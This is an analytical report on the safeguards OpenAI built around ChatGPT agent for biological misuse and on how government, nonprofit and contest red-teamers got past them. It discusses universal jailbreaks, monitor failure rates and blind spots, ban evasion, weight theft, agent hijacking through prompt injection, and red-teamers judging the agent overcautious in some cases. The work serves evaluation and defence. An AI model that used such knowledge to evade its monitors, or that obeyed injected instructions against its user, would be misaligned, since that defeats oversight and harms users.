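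OpenAI had now treated two products as High, though it believed the newer one had probably not reached that level. The label is therefore best read as a decision about safeguards, and it does not show that dangerous capability arrived in July 2025. This is a reasonable way to run a safety policy, but it makes the label less useful to outsiders as a measure of what models can do.

### Trials of novices with models from mid-2025

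Two studies published in February 2026 came closer to measuring uplift directly. Neither listed ChatGPT agent among its models, but both used the closely related o3.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several models, including o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, later, Claude Opus 4. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison.

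This contrasts sharply with OpenAI's quizzes. The participants had much more time and could check one model against another, and nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting as much from the models as they could have.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models helped novices in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that used harmless materials to stand in for the steps of building a virus. The AI group could use OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, along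 with Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 models, and GPT-5 once it came out. The researchers had arranged for the models to run without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the core sequence of three tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also got further through most of the individual steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

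The trial found no evidence of a dramatic effect, but it could not rule out a substantial one on the full sequence. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

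The two studies are consistent if the models of 2025 were good at supplying knowledge but much worse at replacing hands-on laboratory practice. The seven experts had said roughly the same about ChatGPT agent. If so, written tests overstate what a beginner could have achieved with it. The size of the overstatement is uncertain, because the laboratory trial did not include the agent's particular strength in research, and its participants had neither an attacker's motivation nor unlimited time.

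## The safeguards and how outside testers attacked them

By treating the agent as High capability, OpenAI gave up the simplest argument for releasing a model, that it can't do much harm. Stein-Perlman (2025) noted in *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* that this was the first time OpenAI's case for release depended on safeguards.

OpenAI planned for two kinds of attacker seeking help to obtain and use a known biological threat. One was the novice described in its High threshold, and the other was an expert, whom OpenAI added on the advice of biosecurity specialists. OpenAI and the specialists mapped the steps needed to turn a known respiratory virus into a weapon and marked those where a model could help most. OpenAI expected an attacker to need the model's help for weeks or months, so it concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks.

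### Five layers against biological misuse

OpenAI sorted biological content into three classes. Weaponisation meant help that was unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual use meant practical help that could serve vaccine research as well as a weapon. Low-risk dual use meant general explanations, which the agent could give. The safeguards then worked in this order:

1. **Refusal training.** OpenAI trained the model to refuse all weaponisation requests and to keep its answers on dual-use topics free of detailed, actionable help.
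2. **Topic classifier.** A small, fast model checked whether content was about biology. If it was, the system passed it on.
3. **Reasoning monitor.** A slower model worked out which class the content belonged to and whether the user could safely see it.
4. **Account bans.** Automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, looked for users seeking a weapon. OpenAI could ban them and, in extreme cases, notify the police.
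5. **Rapid repair.** A team gathered reports of jailbreaks from social media, the agent's own traffic and a bug bounty, then patched the filters or asked for the model to be retrained.

The two filters ran on all of the agent's traffic and checked the user's messages, the calls to outside tools and the final answer. OpenAI acknowledged that a user might glimpse forbidden material in the running display of the agent's work before the system blocked the answer, but thought the material was unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm.

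OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the agent to answer all ten of the program's biological and chemical safety questions from a fresh chat. Testing was due to begin on 29 July, 12 days after the agent's release. Only applicants OpenAI had vetted could take part, and a non-disclosure agreement covered everything they found. These restrictions kept working attacks from spreading but also prevented outsiders from learning how well the agent had resisted them.

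### Scores for each layer

| Layer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Hard prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs | 0.879 safe answers (o4-mini: 0.779) |
| Refusal training | High-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 0.969 safe answers (o4-mini: 0.905) |
| Topic classifier | Telling biology from other conversations | Recall 0.960, precision 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Telling dangerous biology from other biology, on hard examples | Recall 0.838, precision 0.647 |

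The monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous examples (its recall), and about 65% of its alarms were correct (its precision). OpenAI accepted the false alarms in order to catch more dangerous content. The false alarms affected biologists with legitimate questions, and OpenAI was building a trusted access programme to give vetted researchers a less restricted version. In ordinary use, the share of alarms that were false could have been higher than in the test because dangerous requests are much rarer, or lower because innocent requests are easier to recognise.

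These numbers allow a rough estimate of the layers' combined effect, assuming their errors are independent. The model gave an unsafe answer to 12.1% of the hardest prompts. The system could block such an answer only if both filters worked, which would happen 0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 80.4% of the time. A dangerous answer would therefore get through for 0.121 × (1 − 0.804) ≈ 2.4% of the hardest prompts.

The real figure could be quite different from 2.4%. The rates come from three test sets, one of which included jailbreaks chosen because they had beaten an earlier version of the monitor. The model's and monitor's errors also tend to coincide, since a disguise that makes a request look innocent to the model may work on the monitor too. Attackers can also drop prompts that fail and reuse ones that succeed. Even if 2.4% were correct, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 91% chance of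 succeeding at least once, so without bans, the other layers would only slow that person down.

Tests of GPT-5 provide some evidence on how often the safeguards failed on the same attacks, because OpenAI reused the agent's two filters for it. In a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, participants made 28,367 attempts to get bioweapons help from GPT-5 and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreaks. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58. The other two were grading errors. So the monitor would have caught most of the methods that fooled the model. But the contest focused mainly on getting harmful content out of the model, and testers who tried to beat the whole system did better.

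### Outside attacks on the biological safeguards

OpenAI first recruited 16 experienced red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety to attack a pre-release version of the agent. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal thresholds for biological risk. In each of these cases, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but it did not report how many cases fell into each group. The testers thought the agent had been too cautious in 25 other cases.

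OpenAI also used two days of this traffic to test its enforcement process. The system sent every active red-teamer to human review, and staff banned the accounts. This result is encouraging, but people who attack a system all day are easier to spot than people who ask a few careful questions a week.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, spent 40 hours testing the agent over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which let an attack past some layers of defence but not all. It warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, and that this monitoring could become a single point of failure. It still thought this approach was more robust than checking only the final answer, because the reasoning can reveal how the model interprets the request's purpose. FAR.AI judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had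 tested in a comparable way.

A test as short as 40 hours that finds nothing can only rule out flaws that are fairly easy to find. As a hypothetical example, if testers of this skill needed 100 hours on average to find a complete bypass, and were equally likely to find one in any hour, a 40-hour test would miss it about two times in three.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had more time and much more access. It began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of the agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published that September, the institute had prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, the internal policy on biological misuse and the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI also switched off account bans and, at times, individual safeguards so the testers could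 examine each part separately. The two teams met roughly weekly, and OpenAI strengthened the system between rounds of testing.

At the agent's launch, OpenAI reported seven universal attacks from this work. In September it cited "more than a dozen" vulnerability reports. The two figures are compatible because they count different things. UK AISI had started by testing o3 and an earlier set of safeguards, and the seven were universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. The September figure also covered GPT-5 and included narrower faults, such as product settings that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI did not give a separate total for the agent.

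OpenAI wrote that it had patched all seven attacks and would give UK AISI the updated system for further testing. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* called this the first case its author knew of in which a government body had directly made a model safer. UK AISI later found a jailbreak that got past every layer protecting GPT-5, and OpenAI was still fixing it when it published that model's system card.

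UK AISI thought the full system had become substantially stronger. According to OpenAI's summary of the institute's view, by the end of the rapid rounds a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags while the attacker was developing it. A real attacker would probably have been flagged and eventually banned. The institute's inside knowledge also helped it find failures that would have been much harder for outsiders to find, so its seven attacks probably make the agent look easier to break than it was for the public.

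The AI Security Institute's own publications support the claim of progress, though they don't give results for the agent. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the older one for biological misuse, using a publicly known method, and more than seven hours to develop a new attack on the newer one. Even so, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Xander Davies, who works on its safeguard tests, confirmed in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that his team had found attacks on ChatGPT agent and helped to fix them. He credited the progress mainly to companies' investment in defences, not to smarter models, and thought the field was "a long way from cracking it".

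Seven hours of work would do little to stop an expert with months to spare, but the novice in OpenAI's threat model would probably need much longer to develop such an attack, or would have to get a working one from someone else.

### Bans, persistent jailbreaks and stolen weights

Stein-Perlman considered the safeguards moderately robust and OpenAI's overall effort similar in quality to Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. Stein-Perlman thought the shakiest assumption was that users could not jailbreak the system persistently. Outside testers had found flaws and OpenAI had fixed them, but it remained unclear how hard the next flaw would be to find.

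OpenAI accepted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. It considered the risk small enough because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, people looking for them might be banned, and the company expected to learn of publicly discovered ones and fix them. Fixing public jailbreaks gives little protection against an attacker who keeps one secret. OpenAI would then have to notice the misuse in its own traffic, and a jailbreak that gets past the monitor might also go unnoticed there.

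Stein-Perlman also doubted that bans would work, since a banned user could open more accounts. OpenAI said it had measures to stop people from returning under other accounts, but published no test of them. Agent mode required a paid plan, so each new account cost money and probably left a payment record, which might deter a casual user more than a determined one. Whether bans work matters because UK AISI's reassurance also relied on them, and OpenAI had turned them off during the institute's tests.

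An attacker might also avoid jailbreaks and gather harmless-looking pieces of information over many sessions. OpenAI rated this risk low because novices had gained little in its quiz experiment, but that result is weak evidence about a patient attacker.

All of these defences would fail if someone stole the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief could run the model without filters and train away its refusals. OpenAI said it protected the weights with access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring, and had dedicated security teams to respond to threats. Stein-Perlman called this short passage "vacuous". It is reasonable to withhold some details that could help a thief, but OpenAI could have named the kinds of attacker it expected to stop without giving much away.

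In August, Stein-Perlman (2025) guessed in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that OpenAI's security was slightly above the second level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Stein-Perlman thought the third level was appropriate because criminals might steal a model and publish it. OpenAI had published too little for any outsider to make a better guess.

### Turning the agent against its user

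The agent was also vulnerable to prompt injection, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls agent hijacking. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, written by CAISI staff, explains that the weakness arises because agents usually receive trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single input.

Early access to ChatGPT agent helped CAISI understand its design, and CAISI later attacked the released product. It found two new security vulnerabilities, using ChatGPT agent itself to help find them. They seemed useless to an attacker at first because of the product's other protections, but CAISI combined them with agent hijacking and got past those protections in about half of its attempts. OpenAI wrote that, under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that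 session and impersonated the user on other sites where the user had logged in.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report, and it deserves credit for the speed and for publishing the result. But CAISI found this serious weakness even though OpenAI had already done its own security testing and hired several cybersecurity organisations to attack the agent before launch. CAISI's test cannot rule out further flaws, and OpenAI did not report whether anyone else had used these two.

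Nearly everything public about the government tests of the agent comes from OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that CAISI's work had led to concrete improvements, but referred readers to the companies for details. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* did much the same, and confirmed that the British testers had received non-public tools and information. Both bodies would probably have objected to a badly misleading account, so the main findings are credible. The details are harder to assess. OpenAI later wrote in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that outside assessments should disclose the methods, the resources available and the checks on the results, but it had not published how many attempts were behind CAISI's 50% figure or how many hours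 UK AISI had spent.

OpenAI and FAR.AI gave different impressions of FAR.AI's later work on GPT-5, though both accounts can be true. OpenAI reported a potential attack that bypassed the monitoring but badly reduced the quality of the answers. FAR.AI's newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), reported that its testers had fully bypassed all real-time safeguards before OpenAI fixed the problem.

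### Prompt-injection scores

OpenAI also published the share of test cases in which the agent resisted prompt injection. For the visual browser, it compared the agent with two versions of Operator, one based on GPT-4o and a later one based on o3:

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring planted instructions, text browser | 99.5% | – | – |
| Ignoring planted instructions, visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
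| Protecting data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Protecting data the agent would have to fetch | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The agent ignored irrelevant instructions better than either version of Operator, but did worse than the o3 version on both tests of data theft. The two-point difference could easily be chance. The eight-point difference is harder to dismiss, although OpenAI did not give the number of cases. It is also more troubling, because the agent had connectors and a terminal as well as a browser, and so could fetch private data from more places.

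OpenAI built the visual-browser tests from scenarios that red-teamers had identified, and it tested the model without the product's other defences, such as automated filters and watch mode, so a score of 67% does not mean that a third of real attacks would have succeeded. Confirmations could also help. The model asked for confirmation before relevant actions 91% of the time, and at least 99.9% of the time before high-stakes messages, financial transactions and changes to document permissions. But OpenAI reported those rates as protection against the agent's own mistakes, so they may not hold when an attacker is trying to stop it from asking.

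Fixed tests can also make an agent look safer than it is. When CAISI and UK AISI attacked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while one designed for that model worked 81% of the time. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate across five harmful tasks rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of working, almost all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 tries, so some tasks must have been much harder to make the agent do than others.

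Other developers had the same problem. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though some were much easier to hijack than others. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak* reported that OpenAI, writing about its Atlas browser in December 2025, conceded that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company hoped to keep reducing the risk by finding and fixing attacks quickly.
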